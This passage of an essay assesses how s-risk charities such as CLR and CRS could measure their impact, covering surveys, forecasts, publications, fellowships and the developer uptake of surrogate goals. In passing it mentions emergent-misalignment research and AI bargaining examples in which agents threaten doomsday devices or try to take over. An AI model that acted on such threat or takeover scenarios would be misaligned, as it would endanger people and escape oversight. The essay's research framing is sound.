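The answers also show why an organisation should ask about actions as well as opinions. Gregory Lewis and Max Daniel, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, commented on a series about nuclear weapons. Lewis found it very useful but did nothing differently, while Daniel found it only somewhat useful but reported that it had changed some research.

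An s-risk charity could use such a survey to find out whether people at AI companies had read its work and changed any plans because of it. Those are the middle links of the chain, where the invented paper in the earlier example lost most of its value. CLR considered surveys of this kind in 2020, but it has reported only surveys of people who took part in its own programmes. CRS has not reported any surveys of its intended readers.

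If most of the recipients already belonged to the effective altruism movement, they would probably call a paper useful for the same reasons that led CLR to write it. It would be better evidence of influence if someone at an AI company who had never thought about s-risks changed a training plan after reading the paper.

### Independent experts

Outside experts can find errors that users would miss, such as a flawed proof, a neglected literature or a false belief about how companies train their models. The clearest example at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is its February 2026 workshop on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. According to CLR, outside attendees said that its proposals needed more conceptual groundwork and that it should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR included both in the research agenda it published in April. Criticism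 that changes a plan is more valuable than praise, because the organisation had to give something up to accept it. However, people who accept an invitation to a workshop on SPIs probably already think SPIs are worth studying.

Journals and conferences choose their own reviewers, so those reviewers are more independent. But reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is correct and new, not whether it makes any s-risk less likely. Neither CLR nor CRS has published an assessment of its whole research programme by people it did not choose.

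Independence matters a great deal even when the experts are competent. Suppose a project on conflict between AI systems is useful only if such conflict is a major source of expected suffering and the project's reasoning is sound. A sceptical donor gives the first condition a probability of 30% and the second 50%. (These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.) If the two conditions are independent, the project has a 15% chance of being useful.

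Now two reviewers, each right 80% of the time and with unrelated errors, approve the reasoning. The donor should become 94% confident that the reasoning is sound, and the chance that the project is useful rises to 28%. But if every reviewer takes the importance of AI conflict for granted, more approvals cannot raise that chance above 30%, because none of the reviewers examined the assumption that the donor doubted most.

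In practice, a second reviewer would add less than a fully independent one, because reviewers from the same small community have read the same essays and tend to make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the second approval adds nothing.

The most useful critic may be someone who knows the research well but does not share the ethics behind it. Reviewers who reject the whole enterprise would not help, since they might mark down a good paper because they consider its subject unimportant. CLR briefly had a critic of the first kind in charge of research. In *Summer Update 2025*, Mia Taylor (2025) explained that she was leaving her role as interim research director after six months to work on other priorities, largely because of ethical differences with CLR. Her departure suggests how an organisation can unintentionally lose internal disagreement, because the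 people who disagree about values have the most reason to leave. It is not a judgement on the quality of the research.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

An organisation can also write down, before the year starts, what it expects to happen and how confident it is. CLR could, for example, have given a 70% chance that at least two AI companies would publish work building on its persona research by the end of 2025. Its goal of a leading reputation would then have been one it could clearly fail to meet, and nobody could have changed the definition of success afterwards.

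A common way to score such forecasts is to take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters whose 70% events happen 70% of the time average 0.21. If only half of those events happen, they average 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. An s-risk charity that kept such a record could learn whether it was too optimistic about how readily developers read and adopt its ideas.

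Checking whether an organisation's probability estimates are accurate would take many forecasts. If the events a forecaster rates as 70% likely happen only half the time, there is still about a 6% chance that 14 or more out of 20 will happen, in which case the forecaster would not look overconfident. A charity with a handful of researchers might take several years to collect 20 comparable predictions.

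The method also works only for events that happen soon. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. S-risks have both problems, so a charity could correctly predict whether each of its ideas will be adopted and still be wrong about whether adopting them reduces suffering.

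Neither organisation's yearly reviews contain scored forecasts about its own influence. CRS comes closest by attaching a confidence level to each link in its theory of change, but nobody can score these levels until they are tied to an event and a date. Scored forecasts would be useful because they suffer less from shared assumptions than the other methods do. Whether a company adopts an idea by December, for example, doesn't depend on the ethics of the person who checks. Shared assumptions still affect which events people choose to predict.

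### Grading old research in hindsight

Finally, an organisation can judge work it did years ago by what has become known since. British universities do this on a national scale. According to *Evaluating impact from research* (Reed, Ferré and colleagues, 2021), the universities submitted 6,679 case studies of benefits outside academia to the government's 2014 research assessment, where such benefits made up 20% of the total score. The weight rose to 25% for the 2021 round.

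Reed and colleagues ask for evidence that the research was at least a necessary cause of the benefit. An evaluator can argue that the benefit would not have happened without the research, show that the benefit varied with the research, or trace the mechanism by which the research led to the benefit. Reed and colleagues add that a single project is rarely the only cause, and that more often hundreds of strands of research contribute, some of them decades old.

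S-risk researchers cannot observe the final benefits of their work, but they could still look back to see which of their premises did not last. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was building software for experiments on systems that learn by playing games with one another, and hoped to found a field around bargaining between such systems. By 2022 it was developing tests for large language models. A few former staff and an outside engineer could probably find out within weeks how much of the earlier work carried over, which would help CLR decide how heavily to invest in research on today's models, since these may become outdated just as quickly. CLR's reviews contain no such assessment. Its 2022 review includes a history of the organisation that lists key publications from each period but does not grade them.

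Outsiders have judged at least one piece in retrospect. The 2020 essay on malevolent leaders, by David Althaus of CLR and Baumann of CRS, won third prize in the First Decade Review, a contest for the best writing from the early years of effective altruism. The contest compared the essay with work by many other authors, but the essay was less than three years old and the judges came from the movement it was written for. The prize is good evidence that effective altruists still valued the essay some time after it was published, but much weaker evidence that the essay made a malevolent leader less likely to gain power.

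More time would help, but it would not settle the matter. Reed and colleagues borrow the point from the philosophy of history that later events keep changing the significance of earlier ones, so any evaluation of impact may have to remain provisional. A grader in 2040 could see whether developers had used an idea from 2020 and whether the AI systems of 2040 bargained more safely because of it, but would still have to forecast whether those systems' successors would also bargain more safely.

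## Publications and their reception

An organisation that cannot wait until 2040 to judge its work can at least look at its publications. People who point to publications as a sign of progress may mean that the organisation produced many of them, that peer-reviewed venues accepted them, that many people cited or read them, or that someone well informed praised them. An organisation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

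### Counting outputs

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) counted twelve research reports in its review of 2021. Eleven were posts on forums or its own blog. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the twelfth, a paper on how differing norms can stop AI systems from cooperating.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page also lists twelve outputs for 2021, but only seven of them are among the review's twelve. Three of the other five are papers that appeared in peer-reviewed venues. Caspar Oesterheld co-wrote all three. He had worked at CLR in 2016, and CLR's grant fund awarded him a scholarship for graduate study in 2021. So either one or four of that year's twelve outputs passed academic review, depending on whether CLR may count work by someone it once employed and later funded.

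The full list of 140 outputs includes items as different as an article in *Nature*, a plan for 2027 and a research agenda that CLR marks as superseded. The forum sequence on when technical work could reduce AI conflict accounts for three of the nine entries for 2022, one for the whole sequence and two for its parts. A 2025 conference paper and the 2026 *Nature* article both cover emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts to misbehave in unrelated ways.

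CLR lists five outputs for 2023 and fifteen for 2026, but it did not necessarily achieve three times as much in 2026. Clifton reported significant progress in 2023 on commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit to a demand before the other does, but most of that work was not public. Some of the later increase may come from publishing earlier work.

### Peer review

Sixteen of the 140 entries name a journal, conference or workshop. At least one other entry, a 2019 article on decision theory, was published in the journal *Synthese*, so at least 12% of the entries appeared in such venues. Acceptance shows that specialists outside CLR found the work sound enough to publish. However, CLR often shares the credit. One of the sixteen papers has fourteen authors, and CLR describes its part in the first emergent misalignment paper as a collaboration.

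In a 2025 paper on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé modelled players who each submit a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. They proved that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. A referee can verify that proof without judging whether the builders of future AI systems will let rivals read their code.

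In 2026 CLR posted an analysis of three reasons why an agent might still expect to do better by opting out of SPIs. One is that a bargainer who expects renegotiation to make any conflict less harmful may demand more from the start. The post bears more directly than the theorem on whether SPIs would prevent a catastrophe, but a count of peer-reviewed papers would not include it.

Research funders have worried for years about letting such tallies guide decisions. Curry, de Rijcke and colleagues (2020) warn in *The changing role of funders in responsible research assessment* that narrow indicators lead institutions to adopt similar priorities and to favour lower-risk, incremental work. By November 2020, 2,083 organisations had signed a declaration that criticises judging research by the Journal Impact Factor, which is a journal's average number of citations per recent article. An s-risk charity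 has a further reason to be careful with such measures, because its central subject fits few existing venues.

### Citations and readers

A citation shows that a later author found a work useful or felt obliged to mention it. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) compares the citation counts of 87,739 journal articles, adjusted for differences between fields, with the quality scores that expert assessors gave the articles in Britain's national research assessment. The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

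If citation counts and quality scores both follow bell curves, the more cited of two randomly chosen articles has the higher score about 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.5, and 53% of the time when it is 0.1. Thelwall and colleagues also found no citation count above which every article was excellent. The assessors scored originality, significance and rigour, so even perfect agreement between citations and scores would give an s-risk charity no information about its effect on suffering.

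The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives no citation totals in its reviews of 2021, 2022 and 2025, and describes readership only in words. In 2022 it reported that Tristan Cook's model of how alien civilisations might spread had drawn considerable engagement on two forums. A researcher who had co-written a paper on extraterrestrial civilisations cited the model and called it “fascinating and complete”. The sequence on AI conflict drew little response, although it had appeared where much of CLR's intended audience could see it.

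Readers were thus more interested in aliens than in the subject that took up most of CLR's research effort. Cook had written the report mainly to inform CLR's own priorities, which did not require outside readers. The conflict sequence, however, set out conditions that must hold before technical work on AI conflict can help, and its value depended on outside readers using those conditions to choose projects. Ten such readers might have been enough, but CLR did not report finding them.

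### Informed praise

Someone who understands an organisation's mission can judge whether its work matters for s-risks, which referees and citation counts do not measure. CLR has received a few such judgements in the form of prizes. Baumann's 2018 essay on surrogate goals and Oesterheld's article in *Synthese* were both runners-up for a prize for AI alignment research. The essay on malevolent leaders came second in an EA Forum prize, in addition to its third prize in the First Decade Review. But prizes rank entries against one another, so a high place shows only that the judges preferred the work to most of the other entries.

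Nate Soares's lukewarm testimonial carries some weight because Soares judged CLR by its own goal and had no obvious reason to flatter it. However, Soares was referring to progress that was "legible-to-me", and CLR kept much of its work private, so the verdict may cover only the visible part. The verdict was also generous in one respect, because Soares thought nobody else was trying to do CLR's job and considered any progress laudable.

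Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a warmer testimonial, saying CLR was competent at producing new knowledge in the areas that seemed most important for reducing future suffering. Neither testimonial mentions a result that made a catastrophe less likely. CLR also chose which testimonials to print, and donors don't know how many people it asked.

### Books meant to change values

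The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) cares more about reaching readers than about satisfying peer reviewers. One aim in its strategic plan is to give a broader set of people what it considers compelling reasons to care about the suffering of all sentient beings, whether or not they end up agreeing with CRS. A specialist journal article read by forty philosophers would do little for that aim. CRS gives away its books and essays, and it has announced a newsletter to make its work more accessible (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025).

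Suffering-risk researchers have published few figures on how many people read their work. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022* (2022) reports spending of £81,477.45, but gives no number of readers, downloads or listeners for the essays, podcasts and audiobook it lists. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2024) reported giving out 250 copies of Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* at a conference in London, more than 100 books at another conference, and thousands through all channels. These are counts of books distributed, and people never open many of the free books they take home. Both conferences were for effective altruists, who are probably easier to interest than the wider public.

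There is a little evidence of what readers did after reading these publications. In *New book*, Vinding announced the free release of *Compassionate Purpose*, with endorsements from the philosopher Peter Singer and several psychologists. One commenter wrote that an earlier free book by Vinding had brought them into effective altruism, and that they now worked full-time on improving the lives of others. They added that a draft chapter of the new book had persuaded them to keep a regular bedtime. This is better evidence than a download count because it reports a change in behaviour. But it comes from one enthusiast who chose to comment on Vinding's post, and their job may have nothing to do with s-risks.

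CRS could learn more from an experiment. It could invite people to request a free book, send it immediately to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone six months later about their priorities. Suppose 10% of those still waiting, and 15% of those who had the book, ranked preventing extreme suffering among their top priorities. With about 680 people in each group, CRS would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It has already distributed thousands of books, so an experiment of this size seems feasible. The experiment would not show what people do with their new priorities, and some readers might act on them badly.

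### Research that stays private

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), CLR's predecessor, addressed that danger in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines warn that readers might turn to violence or try to bring about human extinction if they combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should act on their own calculations whatever others think, and that they should follow ideas to unconventional conclusions. The guidelines reject such actions outright and argue that an attempt would probably fail or increase suffering.

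EAF already argued against the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked writers to be sparing with the first. Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks, writing with the least sophisticated reader in mind, and circulating riskier texts privately among researchers. They were also motivated by cooperation with other effective altruist organisations, which were receiving matching advice on how to write about the future. EAF expected this cooperation to bring joint research retreats and better access to large donors.

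In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk said it left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful. If it is right, a low publication count may reflect caution, and publishing more may do harm. A paper on which threats would work best against an AI system could help designers guard against those threats, but it could also help someone make them, and both become more likely as more people read it.

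Some gaps in publication come from unfinished writing rather than caution. The backlog of 2022 consisted of ideas that two researchers had not yet written up. A year later Clifton wrote of "research debt", which CLR planned to reduce by turning internal progress into something it could share. An outsider who sees a year with few publications cannot tell whether the researchers found something dangerous, failed to finish their drafts, or found nothing, so a donor who gives credit for secret work rewards all three equally.

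Unpublished ideas are also unlikely to get as much scrutiny as published ones, so their mistakes are harder to find. Oesterheld, for example, proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann first wrote about them publicly in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Baumann then wrote a post on two obstacles to making them work. In 2021 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a more rigorous version of the idea, and Vojta Kovařík posted a formal treatment of objections to it, having done most of the work during a trial at CLR.

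CLR shows private drafts to selected outsiders, but their reactions can mislead. Some liked the drafts of the conflict sequence, which the wider audience then largely ignored. Secrecy may not keep an idea from spreading either, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, independently considered something similar to surrogate goals.

The balance between the benefits and risks of publishing varies by type of research. CLR publishes many of its experiments on personas, which seems right, because a training technique is little help to anyone who wants to cause suffering, and it benefits from testing by other laboratories. Publishing a detailed account of how to threaten an AI system calls for more caution.

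In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) kept private much of its research on when an intervention is robust enough to carry out without making s-risks worse. This research needs criticism more than anything else CLR does, because a mistake in it could turn later successes into harm. But deciding whether to publish it is hard, since explaining how an intervention could backfire may require describing the catastrophe in detail. One compromise would be to let a few sceptical outsiders read the work in confidence and publish their verdict.

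### Cheaper papers

AI has made all these counts harder to interpret because papers now take much less work to produce. Fifteen outputs in 2026 are weaker evidence of effort than fifteen would have been in 2021.

Citation counts also inflate as more papers are published, if reference lists stay the same length. Researchers' reading time does not grow to match, so the average paper gets less attention. When a researcher reads a paper closely enough to change a project, that is therefore better evidence of the paper's value than it used to be.

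Language models also change what a donor should infer from unpublished research. A backlog of unwritten ideas was a reasonable excuse when each took weeks to write up. Now that a model can turn notes into a readable draft in an afternoon, if work stays private for years, it is more likely that its authors think it dangerous or not good enough to show.

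## Researchers trained and placed

S-risk organisations count the researchers they train and place as well as the papers they publish, because an unpublished idea can still reach an AI company if someone who understands it goes to work there.

The weakest measure is how many people an organisation has contacted, since a call may change nothing. Participants' ratings of a course or event are slightly better, because they record a reaction. A hire shows that somebody was willing to pay for the person's work, and later positions show where people could apply what they had learned. The best measure would be work they do there that makes an s-risk less likely, but neither CLR nor CRS has reported a figure for that.

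### Contacts and ratings

In 2021, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held over seventy calls and meetings with people who might contribute to its mission. In 2022 they were in contact with over 150 such people, and CLR thought that perhaps five to ten of them, or 3% to 7%, could turn out to be really valuable. CLR's later annual reviews do not revisit this guess. Although the number of contacts had roughly doubled, CLR judged its progress in building a community to be very similar to the previous year's, which it had called modest.

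CLR's introductory courses on s-risks had about 30 participants in 2021, 14 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. CLR's main training programme is the Summer Research Fellowship, in which people spend two or three months on a supervised research project.

| Summer | Fellows | Average score for recommending the fellowship, out of 10 | Fellows who joined CLR, according to that year's review |
|---|---|---|---|
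| 2020 | 9 | Not given | At least 4 |
| 2021 | 14 | 9.9 | 3 |
| 2022 | 9 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 10 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 4 | Not given | 1 |
| 2026 | 8 | Too early | Too early |

The 9.9 comes only from fellows who answered the survey, and the Center on Long-Term Risk does not say how many did. The 2022 score of 9.5 probably also leaves out at least one of the nine fellows. If all the answers were whole numbers, the average of nine answers, rounded to one decimal place, could be 9.4 or 9.6 but not 9.5.

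An average of 9.9 also means nearly everyone gave the highest mark, so the score could hardly have risen even if the fellowship had improved. The survey asked whether fellows would recommend that a friend with a similar background apply. Fellows in London now usually earn £4,925 a month and work closely with an experienced researcher. A fellow could recommend the programme for those reasons without intending to work on s-risks.

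People who took CLR's introductory course in 2022 gave it 8.6 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but 7.7 when asked how it compared with an ideal course. The second question is more informative because it prompts criticism and leaves room for a better course to score higher.

### Asking what people would otherwise have done

Some surveys ask participants to compare an event with whatever they would have done instead. In May 2019, EAF held a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 researchers, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI. They said attending was about 4 times as valuable as their alternative. In October 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked the same kind of question at a 33-person retreat, and participants rated it 8.1 times as valuable.

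Both figures are geometric means. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product, so extreme answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary average. For answers of 1, 4 and 100, the ordinary average is 35 and the geometric mean is about 7.4.

Taken literally, 8.1 means that two days at the retreat were worth more than sixteen days of ordinary work, which may be true for someone who met a future employer there. But most of an event's value comes from later projects and jobs, which may not happen, so participants had to forecast it. They also had to estimate the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Some had a reason to rate the retreat generously, because CLR hires people and awards grants.

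The ratio also depends on who attends. Suppose an event gives everyone 8 units of value a day. A student whose ordinary day is worth 1 unit would rate the event at 8 times an ordinary day, and an established researcher whose ordinary day is worth 2 units would rate it at 4 times. The organisers could double their score by inviting students instead of researchers, without improving the event. The rise from 4 to 8.1 may therefore reflect a change in who attended.

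On average, participants in the 2022 retreat also gave a 75.7% chance that they would like to attend a similar event the next year. That seems low for something they rated eight times as good as the alternative, which makes the 8.1 harder to take at face value. However, a first retreat may be worth more than a second.

### Hires and counterfactual impact

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received 67 applications for its first fellowship, in 2020. It made 11 offers and everyone accepted, two of them for the following year. CLR reported at least four hires and two grants "as a direct result", and considered this a good indication that the programme had succeeded.

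The number of fellows CLR hired is a good indication that it liked them. But CLR chose the fellows, supervised them and then decided whom to hire, so the count reflects no outsider's judgement. The number of hires also depends on vacancies. At least 44% of the fellows joined CLR in 2020 and 21% in 2021, but CLR had hired six people for its research team in 2020 and may have needed fewer the next year.

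The Center on Long-term Risk's (CLR) *Summer Research Fellowship* describes what seven past fellows did next, and its examples have the same problem. Three fellows took jobs at CLR and two received grants from CLR's fund, so CLR paid for five of the seven next steps. The other two continued their doctorates, one while working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which CLR staff had helped to set up.

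Measuring what a fellowship contributed means subtracting what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical case, a charity trains ten fellows and hires four. Two of the four would have entered the field anyway, perhaps through another organisation's programme. A third takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, so the fellowship has added one researcher to the field.

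At CLR's current London rate, paying ten fellows for two months costs £98,500, or about £25,000 per hire but £98,500 per extra researcher. If supervising each fellow takes nine working days, the charity also loses 90 days of research.

The report of "four hires" could mean that the fellowship added four researchers to the field, or none. It added four if none of the hires would otherwise have entered the field and none displaced anyone. It added none if three would have entered anyway and the fourth displaced someone equally capable.

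The subtraction can understate the fellowship's value. A displaced candidate may do something else useful, and a person who would have entered the field anyway might have done so a year later or with worse training. The fellowship also lets a charity watch people work before it employs them, which should prevent some bad hires.

Displacement is a real possibility at CLR because so many people apply. A commenter on Clifton's review of 2023 quoted CLR as saying it was surprised by the number of good applications that summer, and CLR reported a record number in 2025. If the abilities of the 67 applicants in 2020 had followed a bell curve, and CLR had ranked them perfectly, the 11th and 12th would on average have differed by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than one point on an IQ test, so swapping them would hardly matter. This reasoning doesn't apply to cancelling the whole fellowship,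 because then nobody would get a place.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has not published an estimate of this kind. In 2020 it said that a more rigorous evaluation of the fellows' experience and how they had benefited was under way, but its next two reviews do not report the results. In its 2021 review, CLR said that the counterfactual influence of its career calls was hard to assess. In 2022 it named several organisations that former fellows had joined, but acknowledged in a footnote that it had "not systematically assessed" how much it had changed their careers.

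The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) could start by following up the applicants it rejected. If two-fifths of its fellows were working on s-risks three years later, compared with a fifth of the applicants who narrowly missed a place, the fellowship would probably account for some of the difference. Choosing at random among the borderline applicants would make the comparison fairer. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 80 people in each group, and CLR has had 64 summer fellows in seven years. A smaller comparison could still reveal an obvious pattern, such as nearly all the rejected applicants entering the field without help.

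### How 80,000 Hours counted career changes

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has gone further in trying to quantify its influence. It first counted "significant plan changes", meaning people who said its advice had led them to change their career plans in a way they expected to do more good. This method counted a student who had chosen a different master's degree the same as someone who had founded an organisation.

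80,000 Hours came to believe that a small share of the career changes it influenced accounted for most of the value, so it began to score each one. A major change could earn hundreds of times as many points as a minor one. Later it replaced the points with an estimate of how many years of highly productive work its advice had added, counting later years for less.

These revisions brought the metric closer to what 80,000 Hours cared about, but made it depend more heavily on staff judgement about a few people. Suppose staff credit 100 people with changes worth 1 point each and one person with a change worth 200, for a total of 300. If that one person's change is really worth 50, the true total is 150, and a careful survey of the other 100 people would not uncover the mistake.

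CLR probably faces the same imbalance, since it expected only five to ten of its 150 contacts to be really valuable. Its contacts could also do harm, so a complete scale would need negative scores as well as positive ones. For example, someone who takes a job in AI could raise expected suffering by helping one developer race another.

### From CLR to OpenAI and out again

Daniel Kokotajlo may be CLR's most influential former employee. He left a philosophy doctorate to work at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He then joined CLR's research team in 2020, became a lead researcher, and left in 2022 for OpenAI's governance team. In a testimonial for CLR, he explained that he had mostly been forecasting AI progress, which benefits from being inside a lab.

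At the end of 2022 this looked like an excellent placement. A friendly former colleague who still mentored CLR's summer fellows was working at one of the companies CLR most needed to reach. But CLR had also lost one of the two researchers responsible for its backlog of unwritten ideas.

The placement lasted about two years. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. That August, he estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). At that rate, a charity that had placed four people in such jobs at the start of the year might have had two left by autumn.

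Yet Kokotajlo may have gained influence by leaving OpenAI. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. In September 2026 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked the senators for much more transparency from AI companies and for less computing power to go into automating AI research.

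CLR can claim only some of the credit for this, because Kokotajlo was already working on the future of AI before CLR hired him. While at CLR, he wrote a series of posts on when advanced AI might arrive, which may have helped him get the job at OpenAI.

It is also unclear how his present work affects s-risks, which he did not mention in his opening talk to the senators. A slower race would give researchers more time to work out how AI systems can bargain safely. But it might also let more developers catch up, so that more rival systems exist when the dangerous ones arrive.

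### Alumni in general AI safety

In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) named organisations that its former fellows had moved to, including the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which both work on AI safety in general. CLR cited these moves as one reason for donors with a broad interest in the long-term future to support it. It did not present them as successes against s-risks in particular.

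Even obedient AI systems can carry out threats against each other. Whether a former CLR fellow working at ARC makes this less likely depends on what they do there. For example, they might notice that a colleague plans to train a model on zero-sum games, and ask whether this could make the model spiteful. CLR has investigated that question, and a researcher who had never worked there might not think to ask it.

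CLR could look for such cases by asking former fellows to name one decision they made differently because of the fellowship. Michael Aird, a 2020 fellow who later worked at Rethink Priorities, volunteered such an example. He drew on parts of CLR's programme when he helped design another research fellowship. A count of job titles would miss this effect, though the effect may have nothing to do with s-risks.

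The question will matter more for recent fellows. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, six of the eight 2026 fellows are working on personas, which other AI safety groups also study. They should find it easier to get jobs elsewhere than someone who spent the summer on s-risk strategy, and their employers may have no interest in s-risks.

### Losing the people one has trained

CLR's leadership changes in 2025 are evidence both for and against the fellowship. Clifton stepped down as executive director, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director. When Taylor left in August, Cook stayed on and Niels Warncke led the experimental research. All three successors had come through the summer fellowship, so a count of junior hires understates the programme's value to CLR.

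A count of hires doesn't fall when people leave. Clifton reported that three staff members left CLR in 2023 and two joined, so the count would have shown a gain of two in a year when the staff shrank by one. CLR's trustees named staff retention as a key risk in their reports for 2023 and 2024.

Departures have also reduced CLR's capacity to train people. Its community-building work slowed in 2023 after the staff responsible left. CLR then hired a new community manager, Winston Oswald-Drummond, who had previously worked at CRS, according to an older CLR team page. Such a move fills a gap at one s-risk charity without adding anyone to the field. CLR cut the work back again in late 2024, as temporary contracts ended and the leadership changed, and gave it low priority in 2025. That summer it took only four fellows, though it said it kept the group small to provide good mentoring and keep its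 hiring standards high.

Some people who leave the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) stay involved. Clifton moved into an advisory role that included research, and both he and Taylor now sit on its board of trustees, according to CLR's current team page. As a trustee, Taylor can still question CLR's strategy, which partly makes up for the loss of an internal critic.

Daniel Tan, CLR's only reported hire from the 2025 fellowship group, has been on sabbatical with Arcadia Impact's alignment team since May 2026. If the move becomes permanent, as it may, CLR will have kept Tan for less than a year. During the fellowship, however, Tan developed the work that became inoculation prompting, a technique for steering what a model learns from its training, which other laboratories can use whether or not Tan returns.

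## Adoption of surrogate goals by AI developers

A company can also adopt an idea without hiring anyone who has worked on it. Adoption is harder to achieve than a publication or a placement, because the developer has to change something it builds. Surrogate goals are a good test case because Baumann proposed them publicly in 2017 and the idea is specific enough that an outsider could in principle tell whether a company had used it.

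### How a surrogate goal works

Oesterheld and colleagues explain the idea with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves. If the agent refuses and Alice keeps her word, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Bob can protect the business by giving his agent the surrogate goal described earlier, so that it treats burning $100 as just as bad as spending $100 on hostile adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead of running the adverts. If the agent refuses her demand and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

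In an invented example, Alice makes 100 such threats and always keeps her word, and the agent gives in 60 times. Without the surrogate goal, Bob leaves 60 markets and suffers 40 advertising campaigns. With it, he still leaves 60 markets, but Alice burns $4,000 instead of running the campaigns. She gains and pays as much as before, so the surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion. It does remove the harm that follows a refusal, which is what matters most if the threat is to create vast numbers of suffering minds.

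This works only if the goal is credible, because Alice has no reason to threaten to burn banknotes if she suspects that the agent will treat it as harmless. The agent must also give both threats equal weight, for the reasons given earlier. Finally, the goal must apply only to threats. Otherwise, the agent might spend Bob's money trying to stop people from burning banknotes even when no one is making a threat.

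If the agent gives both threats exactly equal weight, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money, so DiGiovanni allows for a small premium. With a 5% premium, the agent would respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $105 on adverts. This could compensate Alice for the risk that the surrogate goal isn't genuine. Bob could instead make the agent less willing to give in to threats of adverts. But if Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob would suffer more advertising campaigns than if he had left the agent alone.

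A surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, and Bob can adopt it without knowing how strong her position is. Each of his simpler options lacks one of these advantages. An agent that never gives in would make Alice worse off, so she would have a reason to obstruct it. Bob could instead pay her to leave him alone, but he would then have to estimate how much she could otherwise extort.

### Safe Pareto improvements

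Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). In DiGiovanni's definition, each agent has a program, which is a rule for what to do given the other agents' programs. Let p be the list of programs the agents would otherwise use, P the set of all the lists they might use, and uᵢ the payoff to agent i. A change f to the programs is an SPI if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P

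The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every p, so nobody has to predict how the agents would have bargained.

Another kind of SPI is renegotiation. In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B are negotiating over what values to give a successor AI. A demands a 50% share for its values whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device. Each agent could instead keep its demand but add a rule that if the other has a matching rule and they still fail to agree, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices. Both prefer such a conflict to the original outcome.

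The agents do not have to agree on what division would be fair, which even very capable AI systems might fail to do. They also make the same demands as before. An SPI of this kind therefore doesn't cause conflict by raising demands or make anyone easier to exploit by lowering them, as long as nobody changes their demands because they expect an SPI.

However, the definition requires only an improvement on what would otherwise have happened, and in the example A and B still fight for control. It also counts only the payoffs of the agents who are bargaining. DiGiovanni mentions an SPI in which the two sides honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If the simulation were detailed enough to contain sentient soldiers, it could involve a great deal of suffering, but the arrangement would still be an SPI if both agents preferred it.

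The theory now extends beyond surrogate goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do. In disarmament, for example, players promise not to take certain actions. In a token game, they announce otherwise meaningless moves, having first promised that these announcements will determine what they do in the real game. The paper gives efficient ways to decide whether an SPI exists in some cases and proves the problem NP-hard in others, which means that probably no fast method works every time.

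### How far the idea has got

Uptake by developers can go through six steps, from knowing about an idea to preventing harm with it.

| Step | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Known | Baumann's public proposal (2017); Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory (2021) |
| Discussed | CLR's workshop on proposals for AI companies (February 2026); its research agenda and planned pitch (April 2026) |
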